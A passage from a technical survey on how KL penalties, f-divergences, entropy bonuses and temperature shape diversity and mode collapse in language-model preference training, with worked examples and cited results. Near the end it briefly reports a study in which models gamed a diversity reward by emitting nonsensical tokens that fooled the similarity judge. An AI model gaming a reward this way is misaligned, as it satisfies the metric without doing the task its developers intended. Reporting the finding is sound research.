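Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models really are so lopsided by generating two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing their probabilities. The split between the two answers was very often close to 0/100, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are responsible. If each additional token has a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. But the probability of an opinion is the sum over all the texts that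 express it, so a huge ratio between two texts doesn't imply a huge ratio between two opinions.

### Why values of β are hard to compare

The rewards enter the optimal policy only after division by $\beta$. Xiao and colleagues make this explicit by rewriting the objective as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r/\beta\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Doubling both $\beta$ and every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a reported $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards.

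If a reward model reproduces the labellers' frequencies, Bradley–Terry fixes the scale of its rewards, so an 80/20 split always corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. Real reward models can get this scale wrong. If an overconfident one predicts 94/6 where people split 80/20, its gap is twice as large, so training with $\beta=0.2$ gives the same policy as an accurate reward model with $\beta=0.1$. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest that $\beta$ may be useful for correcting a reward model's scale, although they count any value other than 1 as a source of bias when the reward model is perfect.

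Verifiable rewards have no such natural scale. A developer who gives a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0 could equally have chosen 10 and 0. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, training can multiply the odds between two answers by at most about 22,000.

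### Ties

If two answers earn the same reward, the second term of the log-ratio is zero at every $\beta$, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference model. Changing $\beta$ therefore doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the more common one.

Suppose labellers are evenly split on a question, but the SFT model takes one side 95% of the time. Under this rule, the tuned model would also take that side 95% of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. An entropy bonus with $\alpha=\beta$ would flatten the split to 81/19.

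Ties are also standard in mathematics and programming, where every correct answer usually earns the same reward. Suppose a reference model answers a problem wrongly 90% of the time, gives a common correct proof 9% of the time and gives a rare correct proof 1% of the time. With a small $\beta$, the wrong answers nearly vanish, and the model gives the common proof about 90% of the time and the rare one about 10%. The common proof is still nine times as likely as the rare one, but the rare one is about ten times as likely as it was before training. The chance of seeing the rare proof at least once in 20 attempts rises from 18% to 88%.

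More generally, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy raises the probability of every correct answer that the reference model can give. It therefore also raises pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If pass@k falls on the training problems, the model must not have reached the optimal policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the tie rule in a small simulation of a policy choosing among 100 tokens. The reference made one of two equally rewarded options 15 times as likely as the other, and so did the trained policy. The policy had started uniform, so the KL penalty introduced the imbalance.

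They then trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. They repeated this with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. Most runs earned nearly the full reward, but all except one of those with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the model had already favoured before this training. With a modified reward, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often.

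The experiment shows a serious loss of variety, but the optimal policy doesn't explain it. By the tie rule, the model should have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s, so no run should have ended with only 1s or only 2s. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens during training than of an optimal policy that lacks variety.

Without a KL term, the objective doesn't specify a ratio between correct answers, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the model's final mixture of them then depends only on the course of training. In theory, a KL penalty of any positive strength leaves only one optimal mixture, though in the integer experiment the penalty was too weak to have much practical effect.

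Keeping the reference model's ratios is valuable only if the reference is itself varied. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested KL penalties with $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model. On the PantryPlan task, the model scored 0.91 on the paper's diversity measure before training and 0.93 after training at $\beta=0.3$. It solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than with a method that rehearsed correct solutions found during training. On the MathIR task, the same penalty again gave more diversity than the rehearsal method (0.099 against 0.039), but the penalty was strong enough to preserve the starting distribution and so prevented the model from learning the task. The model solved only 20.7% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 81.6% with the rehearsal method.

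### When a rare answer has a higher reward

If the rarer answer earns more, the two terms of the log-ratio pull in opposite directions. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the value of $\beta$ at which the answers are equally likely:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{flip}}=\frac{r_2-r_1}{\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)},$$

where $y_2$ is the rarer answer. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, while the rare one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The preference flips at $0.25/1.90\approx0.132$. In their simulation, the trained policy favoured the common answer at $\beta=0.15$ and the rare one at 0.10, as predicted. Considering only these two answers, the formula gives the following shares:

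| β | Common answer, reward 0.75 | Rare answer, reward 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| reference model | 87% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.132 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.01 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

Reducing $\beta$ first makes this pair more even and then collapses it onto the other answer. No single value of $\beta$ can fix this for every pair, because each pair has its own flipping point and a training run has only one $\beta$. A large $\beta$ leaves more answers with substantial probability, including bad ones. At $\beta=0.5$, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 rises by a factor of only 7.4 relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0.

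Rarity is therefore not much of a handicap for an answer that people clearly prefer. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a thousandth of the probability of its rival, but 80% of labellers prefer the rarer answer. The flipping point is 0.2, and at $\beta=0.1$ the preferred answer becomes about a thousand times as likely as its rival. If only 51% prefer it, the flipping point is about 0.006, and at $\beta=0.1$ the answer stays almost as rare as before.

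In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) extend the argument from single answers to strategies, which are groups of solutions that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. They prove that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough multiple of $\beta$, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best one. The same holds when they replace KL with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average.

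How soon this happens depends on what the policy can control. Suppose one method solves a problem 80% of the time and another 70% of the time, the reference model uses them equally, and $\beta=0.01$. If the policy can choose only the method, and chance determines whether the attempt succeeds, the optimal policy favors the better method by $e^{0.1/0.01}$, or about 22,000 to 1. If the policy can also learn which attempts with each method will succeed, it keeps the successful attempts from both methods, and the odds are only 8 to 7. Real models presumably fall in between.

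In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models dropped abruptly late in training, even with a KL or JS penalty. An optimal policy's average reward is never lower than the reference model's, so a collapse in accuracy, at least on the training problems, means that training missed the optimum. The result therefore doesn't directly confirm Huang and colleagues' theorem about optimal policies.

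### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

Many researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL puts the policy first, as in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and forward KL puts it second. According to the textbook rule, minimizing reverse KL "seeks modes", settling on one peak of a distribution, while minimizing forward KL "covers mass", spreading probability over all the peaks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still relies on this rule, arguing that the usual methods for verifiable rewards are susceptible to mode collapse because they minimize reverse KL.

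The rule comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Suppose the target has two separate peaks and the model is a single bell curve, so it cannot match the target. Reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability where the target has almost none, so the best fit sits on one peak and avoids the gap between the two. Forward KL heavily penalizes missing any region where the target has probability, so the best fit is a wide curve over both peaks and the gap.

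A flexible model doesn't need to compromise, because both divergences reach their minimum of zero only when the model equals the target. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that can set the probability of each option independently, which recovers both peaks whichever divergence they minimize. They count language models as flexible, and the flexible case is the relevant one for the optimal policy. A real model may still have to compromise, which is how Kruszewski and colleagues explain the lost diversity.

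There is also a second confusion. The textbook rule concerns the distance between a model and a fixed target, but the penalty in preference training measures the distance from the reference model, and changing it changes the target. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* puts the point this way: the regularizer determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimal policy is

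$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with this penalty is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL towards any fixed target, except in trivial cases. The promise of covering mass therefore doesn't carry over automatically.

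They conclude that under common settings both penalties tend to concentrate probability on a single high-reward region. The two formulas do so at very different speeds, however. For two answers with equal reference probabilities and an 80/20 split among labellers, they give:

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80/20 | 76/24 |
| 0.1 | 99.9999/0.0001 | 96.5/3.5 |
| 0.01 | practically 100/0 | 99.6/0.4 |

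As $\beta$ falls, the minority's share shrinks exponentially under reverse KL but only roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under forward KL, which leaves a minority view rare but findable. Forward KL also preserves answers that nobody wants. If half of the reference model's answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, then at $\beta=0.1$ about 5% of the optimal policy's answers are wrong under forward KL, compared with less than 0.01% under reverse KL. The comparison depends on using the same $\beta$ for both penalties. Reverse KL with $\beta\approx0.42$ would produce the same 96.5/3.5 split.

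Both kinds of KL belong to a larger family, the f-divergences:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Reverse KL uses $f(u)=u\ln u$ and forward KL uses $f(u)=-\ln u$. The JS divergence and the α-divergences, whose parameter has nothing to do with the entropy weight $\alpha$, also belong to the family. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived the relation between reward and optimal policy for many of them:

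$$r(y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)+\text{constant}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards must therefore have the same ratio of new to old probability. This holds for all these divergences, so none of them raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to that of an equally rewarded common one.

Xiao and colleagues had already argued that switching to another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias that comes from the reference model. They add that switching is worse in one respect, because only reverse KL can reproduce the labellers' split exactly, which it does when $\beta=1$ and the reference is even. Their formula for the general case omits the constant above, but their conclusion still holds when it is included. Forward KL gives 76/24 in the first row of the table, where people split 80/20.

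### Evidence in favour of other divergences

Wang and colleagues used their relation to build f-DPO, a version of DPO that works with different divergences. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then sampled 25 answers to each test prompt. Reverse KL gave the highest accuracy on the preferences (67.2%) and the lowest entropy (12.25). Forward KL gave the highest entropy (13.01), with less overlap between answers and more distinct word pairs, but its accuracy was only 54.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. JS was close to reverse KL on both accuracy (66.8%) and entropy (12.31).

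These results show that the choice of divergence changes the balance between diversity and fit to preferences. They don't show that forward KL gives a better balance, since a larger $\beta$ with reverse KL should also trade accuracy for diversity. Slocum and colleagues, who used f-DPO as a baseline, found that α-divergences beyond forward KL produced incoherent text.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a model that stays close to its reference cannot lose much calibration. For KL, the expected calibration error can rise by at most

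$$2\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}\Big].$$

The guarantee is useful only for very small changes. Calibration error cannot exceed 1, and the bound reaches 1 when the divergence for each prompt is 0.125. Moving a two-answer question from 50/50 to 90/10 already produces a divergence of 0.37.

The best results for alternative divergences come from training with verifiable rewards. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL. They compared forward-KL and JS penalties with a reverse-KL penalty and with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a penalty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within one attempt and within 16 attempts on Bird, the benchmark closest to the training data, and within 16 attempts on Spider, a less similar benchmark. It also gives the average on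 mathematics tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Model | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward KL did no better than reverse KL on Bird, but it did better on tasks unlike the training data, where the model trained with reverse KL had lost much of its earlier ability. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to reverse KL's mode-seeking. But the optimal policy for correct-or-wrong rewards would not reduce pass@k on the training problems, and it can't be used to predict results on other tasks, where the model received no reward. Li and colleagues also describe such forgetting as a problem of neural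 networks, one that reinforcement learning would not have in principle if the model could store each case separately.

Li and colleagues' method differs from ordinary regularization in where it applies the penalty as well as in the divergence. Before training, they sampled eight answers to every prompt from the Llama model. If at least six were correct, they applied the new penalty to that prompt, using stored correct answers, and they left the harder prompts without a penalty. The forward-KL version therefore amounts to continued training on the model's own correct answers, and they call it a rehearsal mechanism.

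With the JS penalty on all the training prompts, the model solved 76.6% of Bird problems within 16 attempts, more than before training, but its single-attempt score fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO. When the penalty was restricted to the 8% of prompts that the model had answered correctly all eight times, it solved 73.5% within 16 attempts and 61.4% in a single attempt. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing which answers to preserve, which a divergence applied equally to every prompt cannot do.

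## Whether entropy and divergence count wordings or meanings

The entropy and KL formulas so far treat every complete text as a separate answer, so two texts that differ by a comma count as no more alike than two that give opposite advice. Measuring whether a model keeps a range of viewpoints requires grouping texts by the viewpoint they express. Both quantities then split exactly into one part for how probability is spread across the groups and another for how it is spread across phrasings within each group.

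### Splitting the entropy

Suppose every answer $y$ has one meaning $m$, such as the side it takes on a contested question. The probability of the answer is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its wording given that meaning, so $\pi(y)=\pi(m)\,\pi(y\mid m)$. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and averaging gives the chain rule:

$$H(\text{answer})=H(\text{meaning})+\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[H(\text{wording}\mid m)\big].$$

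Researchers call the first term semantic entropy. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) likewise divides an answer into an intent and a phrasing, and notes that a model normally determines both at once, without writing out the intent.

Consider a policy that expresses one view in four equally likely wordings. Its entropy is $0+\ln 4\approx1.39$. A second policy expresses two equally likely views, each in two equally likely wordings, and its entropy is $\ln 2+\ln 2=\ln 4$. An entropy bonus rewards the two policies equally, and a developer who tracked only total entropy would not notice if training turned the second into the first. The study of Olmo 3 mentioned earlier found a similar pattern in practice, with meaning less varied after training but vocabulary about as varied as before.

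An entropy bonus also affects the balance between views. If a view has $N_m$ acceptable wordings, its wording entropy is highest, at $\ln N_m$, when the policy uses them all equally. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, no KL penalty and a reward $r(m)$ that depends only on the view, the objective reduces to a choice among views:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_m\big[r(m)+\alpha\ln N_m\big]+\alpha H(\text{meaning}),\qquad \pi^*(m)\propto N_m\,e^{r(m)/\alpha}.$$

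The entropy bonus works like an extra reward for views that can be phrased in many ways. If two views earn equal rewards, but one has eight wordings and the other has two, the optimal policy gives them 80% and 20%, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The split would be the same even if most of the population held the second view, as long as labellers rated the answers equally good.

A difference in reward can offset this. At $\alpha=0.1$, the view with fewer wordings becomes as likely as the other if about 53.5% of labellers prefer it. But the number of wordings grows exponentially with length. If one view takes ten more tokens to express, with two acceptable choices at each, it has 1,024 times as many wordings, and labellers would have to prefer the shorter view by two to one to offset this.

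Adding a KL penalty weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose the reference model splits its answers evenly between the two views, and evenly among each view's wordings. With $\alpha=\beta$ and equal rewards, the optimal split is 67/33 in favour of the view with eight wordings. Slocum and colleagues prove that their method can reproduce a population's preferences, apart from the influence of the reference model, but their proof treats each answer as a single text. That assumption holds for a multiple-choice question with answers A to D, where every view has one wording. In free text, the same settings would favour the views with the most wordings.

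### What the KL penalty charges for losing a view

The divergence from the reference model splits in the same way:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{answers})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{meanings})+\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{wordings}\mid m)\big].$$

Suppose the reference model gives 25% to each of four texts, two wordings of each of two views. A policy that drops one view and gives 50% to each wording of the other has a divergence of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ from the reference. A policy that keeps both views but only one wording of each, again at 50% each, has the same divergence and so the same penalty.

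Unlike an entropy bonus, a KL penalty doesn't favour views for having more wordings. If all texts earn the same reward, the views keep their reference proportions. But a reward for style can change the balance between views, because a view's share under the optimal policy depends on the rewards of all its wordings:

$$\pi^*(m)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid m)}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

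Suppose the reference model expresses two views equally often. A well-phrased tenth of the texts for the second view get a reward of 0.5, and all other texts get 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the second view's share rises from 50% to 94%, even though labellers rewarded only the phrasing.

The cost of losing a view is small. If the reference model splits 60/40 between two views and the policy moves to 99/1 without changing how it words each view, the divergence is

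$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.60}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.40}\approx0.46$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Removing the minority view altogether costs $\ln(1/0.6)\approx0.51$ nats. At $\beta=0.1$, that is a penalty of about 0.05 in reward. Moving from 60/40 to 100/0 raises the average reward by 0.4 times the gap between the two views, so it more than pays for itself once the gap exceeds 0.13. A 54/46 split among labellers is enough. Rarer views are cheaper still to remove. Dropping a view that the reference model gives 10% of the time costs 0.11 nats, and dropping one that it gives 1% of the time costs 0.01.

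Changes in wording can increase the divergence far more than removing a view does. If the reference model has two equally likely choices at each of 50 tokens and the policy always picks the same one at each, the divergence is $50\ln 2\approx35$ nats, nearly 70 times the divergence from removing the 40% view.

Real training runs reach divergences of this larger size. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) reports them for Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to write 53-token summaries. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, ended about 25 and 24 nats from the reference model with $\beta=0.05$. DPO ended about 64 and 54 nats away. The PPO figures come to roughly 0.46 nats per token, so moving a model from 60/40 to 99/1 on a contested question would add about as much divergence as training added for one average token of a summary.

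*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.001. It reports that the divergence was typically below 100 and says the penalty might have been unnecessary. With that coefficient, removing the 40% view would reduce the reward by 0.0005. None of these totals shows that a model lost any views, but a penalty this small would have done very little to prevent it.

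Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. This is 0.43 nats for the best of three answers, slightly less than the move from 60/40 to 99/1, and only about 10 nats for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the original model for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized a model. They note that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little divergence.

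The divergence can also be broken down by token. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) state in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the divergence between two distributions over whole answers equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measured these token divergences between models trained by reinforcement learning and their base models on mathematics problems. The divergences were largest at the start of the response, where training had shifted probability towards particular first words. Later in the response, the two models agreed much more closely when given the same preceding text.

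An opening phrase that seems to be only a choice of wording can also determine how the model goes on to solve the problem. Tokens therefore can't be sorted into a fixed group that affects meaning and another that affects only wording, which makes it hard to control either meaning or wording without affecting the other.

### Randomness per token and per answer

Developers usually adjust a model's randomness one token at a time. Token-level temperature $\tau$ raises every next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Sequence-level temperature does the same to the probabilities of whole answers:

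$$\pi_{\text{token}}(y)=\prod_t\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})^{1/\tau}}{Z(y_{<t})},\qquad \pi_{\text{sequence}}(y)=\frac{\pi(y)^{1/\tau}}{Z}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and each $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The token-level version has a separate constant for every partial text, so it can change which answer is most likely.

Suppose someone asks whether a town should build a tram line. The model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "No" it stops. After "Yes" it continues with "build it" 70% of the time and "go ahead" 30% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the two methods give:

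| Answer | Original | Token-level, τ = 2 | Sequence-level, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, build it" | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| "Yes, go ahead" | 18% | 22% | 25% |
| "No" | 40% | 45% | 37% |
| Both "yes" answers | 60% | 55% | 63% |

Raising the token-level temperature makes "No" the most likely answer, although "Yes, build it" was more likely at first. This happens because each "yes" answer depends on two random choices, and the higher temperature flattens both. Sequence-level temperature keeps the answers in their original order of likelihood. Slocum and colleagues show that their method, which gives entropy a separate weight, is equivalent to applying a sequence-level temperature to the optimal DPO policy. They consider keeping the order an important advantage, because the answers that most people prefer remain the most likely.

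However, keeping the order of the texts doesn't preserve the balance of views. Sequence-level temperature raises the share of "yes" from 60% to 63%, and the share approaches 67% as the temperature increases, because two of the three texts say yes. Under token-level temperature, the split approaches 50/50 only because each side happens to have one possible first token. If the model could also begin a positive answer with "Sure", a high token-level temperature would favour positive answers too.

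Sequence-level temperature is also much harder to apply. To set the probability of "Yes" correctly, the software has to calculate how much uncertainty remains after it. For real text, that means summing over an enormous number of possible continuations.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) propose an approximation that adjusts the probability of each possible next token based on how much entropy is predicted to follow it. They prove that, with accurate enough predictions, this adjustment could correct a model's entropy without making the model worse at predicting human text. But the procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible token, and they call it impractical.

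Entropy bonuses come in the same two forms. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a bonus applied directly to token entropy encourages uncertainty at the points the model has already reached, while a bonus on the entropy of the whole answer also rewards earlier tokens for leading to points with more uncertainty. In the tram example with equal rewards and no KL penalty, a direct bonus at each token would lead to a 50/50 split between "yes" and "no", and a bonus on the whole answer would lead to 67/33, regardless of what the town's residents think.

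### What token-entropy bonuses do in practice

The examples above allow only sensible words, but a language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. A bonus on token entropy rewards the model for spreading probability over all of them. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a model's first-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning with a simple entropy bonus. Before training, a few meaningful tokens had nearly all the probability. Afterwards the distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens had moved up the ranking. The paper recommends exploring only within a "nucleus" of tokens to which the original model already gave high probability.

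The size of the entropy bonus is difficult to set. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, found that entropy collapsed under GRPO alone but "exploded" when they added an objective that maximized it. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* describes earlier experiments in which a small coefficient barely controlled entropy, a large one made it grow rapidly, and one that kept it stable gave results no better than the baselines. In the paper's own mathematics experiments, GRPO with an entropy bonus had high entropy but low coverage of solutions. The paper suggests this is because the bonus favours surprising tokens even when they lead to wrong answers. The same bonus did help with programming.

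Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, tested a wide range of entropy bonuses by training four 410-million-parameter Pythia models from scratch. The bonus, with weight $\lambda$, was part of pretraining, and the models had no preference training, so the results show how the bonus affects text but not how it interacts with a reward model. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. Distinct-4 is the share of four-word sequences in the output that are distinct.

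| λ | Perplexity | Distinct-4 | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | 0.282 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 53.6 | 0.406 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 239.3 | 0.696 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 786.5 | 0.803 | 0.054 |

Mahapatra considers $\lambda=5$ the best setting and argues that the higher perplexity reflects greater diversity, not lower quality. The measurements don't establish this, because a model that chose words at random would also have high perplexity and very few repeated sequences, and the study didn't measure whether the text made sense or how many different ideas it contained. The weakest bonus, $\lambda=0.1$, looks more promising. Distinct-4 rose by 44% while perplexity rose by 11%, and the average frequency of 24 stylistic features, such as lists and semicolons, was closest to that of human writing.

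Cao, Valiant and Liang give another reason not to treat entropy as a measure of range. They compared the entropy of models' own text with their log loss on human text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token a person wrote. The two are equal when a model's entropy is calibrated. In tests of base models with up to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and code, entropy per token rose above the log loss as the generated text grew longer, because the models were building on their own mistakes. Earlier work had found that text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent. Larger models were little better calibrated on articles and stories, but moderately better on code.

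Lowering the temperature reduced this excess entropy but raised the log loss, meaning the models gave less probability to what people had written. Instruction tuning had the same effect, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Cao, Valiant and Liang use log loss to measure diversity because a model can have a low log loss only if it gives reasonable probability to the whole range of human text. By that measure, a base model can have too much entropy and still miss some of what people write.

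Token entropy is still related to meaning, though. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) sampled repeated answers from base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and found that answers with higher entropy per token also differed more in meaning. The relationship was nearly three times as strong in the tuned models, perhaps because tuning removes so much variety of wording that the remaining uncertainty is mostly about content. But this correlation doesn't show that adding entropy through a bonus would produce more meanings, because prompts that invite many different answers would increase both entropy and variety of meaning.

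Some researchers want to apply entropy bonuses selectively. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that entropy is higher at tokens where a model plans or changes direction than at tokens where it carries out a step. It concludes that regularization should work on individual tokens, not whole sequences. This is a reasonable way to encourage exploration in mathematics, where high-entropy tokens may mark a choice between methods. It is less clear that it would help preserve a range of viewpoints, because a high-entropy token may also mark a choice between synonyms.

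### Regularizing entropy over meanings

The more direct solution is to reward only the first term of the chain rule. Suppose the objective has the usual KL penalty and a bonus $\alpha H(\text{meaning})$, and all wordings of a view earn the same reward. The optimal policy then leaves the wording within each view as it was in the reference model, and the shares of the views are

$$\pi^*(m)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;e^{r(m)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

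The number of wordings no longer affects the result. In the earlier example, where one answer has eight wordings and the other has two, an even split in the reference model stays even instead of becoming 67/33.

This bonus doesn't depend on how many wordings each answer has, but it does depend on how the answers are clustered. As $\alpha$ grows, the policy approaches equal shares for every cluster of meaning. In Slocum and colleagues' imagined survey on income inequality, the four positions would each get 25%, although 55% of people chose a higher minimum wage and 10% chose lower taxes. If the clustering also separated a small increase in the minimum wage from a large one, there would be five clusters, and the two for the minimum wage would together get 40%. On a factual question, the bonus would move probability from the right answer to wrong ones.

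How answers are clustered depends on the task and on the researcher. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) labels generated stories by attributes such as location and calculates the entropy of the labels, so two stories with different plots but the same location count as identical for that attribute. *Intent Factored Generation* uses a looser definition of equivalence for longer texts, because small differences in content would otherwise put nearly every answer in its own cluster.

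For mathematics, Cao, Bai and colleagues cluster solutions by their final answer. This is easy to check, but it counts two different proofs of a result as one meaning and two different wrong answers as two meanings. They treat the resulting semantic entropy as a sign of difficulty rather than using it as a bonus, and train the model first on problems where its answers mostly agree, then on problems where they vary. They also add a KL penalty on low-entropy tokens to keep token entropy from collapsing. The combination outperformed other entropy-based methods on six benchmarks with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the benchmarks measured reasoning ability, not the range of meanings.

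Other methods also use clusters without necessarily rewarding their entropy. According to *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026), Seed-GRPO and EMPO use entropy over clusters to adjust training updates. The paper argues that such measures can miss differences within a cluster, and it describes an alternative that replaces fixed clusters with degrees of similarity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies a score for difference in meaning by a score for quality, so an unusual but bad answer gains little.

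Rewarding rare answers comes closer to a true entropy bonus over meanings. If an answer with meaning $m$ earns an extra $-\alpha\ln\pi(m)$, the average extra reward is exactly $\alpha H(\text{meaning})$. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related method, outcome-based exploration, which gives bonuses for final answers that the model has rarely produced. It reports that this reduced entropy collapse and improved accuracy. In mathematics, however, once a model usually gets a problem right, its rare final answers are wrong. The bonus therefore helps a model find solutions during training, but the spread it encourages isn't the one a finished model should have.

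All these methods have to estimate meanings from a limited number of samples. If a model expresses a view 5% of the time, a batch of eight answers will include it only about a third of the time. The methods also need an automatic judge of similarity, and a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used reinforcement learning to encourage diversity in simulations of interacting language models. The measured semantic distance between simulations increased, but the models achieved this by repeating nonsensical tokens that differed from one simulation to another.

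## How training in practice departs from the ideal solution

Training would reach the optimal policy $\pi^*$ if it evaluated every possible answer exactly and ran for long enough. Real runs sample a few answers per prompt, estimate the KL penalty from those samples and stop after a limited number of steps. Stopping early can leave a model with more spread than $\pi^*$, while sampling tends to remove spread that $\pi^*$ retains.

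### Answers that training rarely samples

PPO and GRPO learn only from answers that the model generates. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, often eight or sixteen, and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get its advantage. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight, and training can't reinforce a missing answer, however good it is.

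Larger groups would not remove the problem, because even the exact gradient favours common answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows this for a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes with probabilities $p_i\propto e^{z_i}$. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, each $z_i$ changes at the rate $p_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the outcome's advantage. The ratio of two outcomes therefore changes as

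$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

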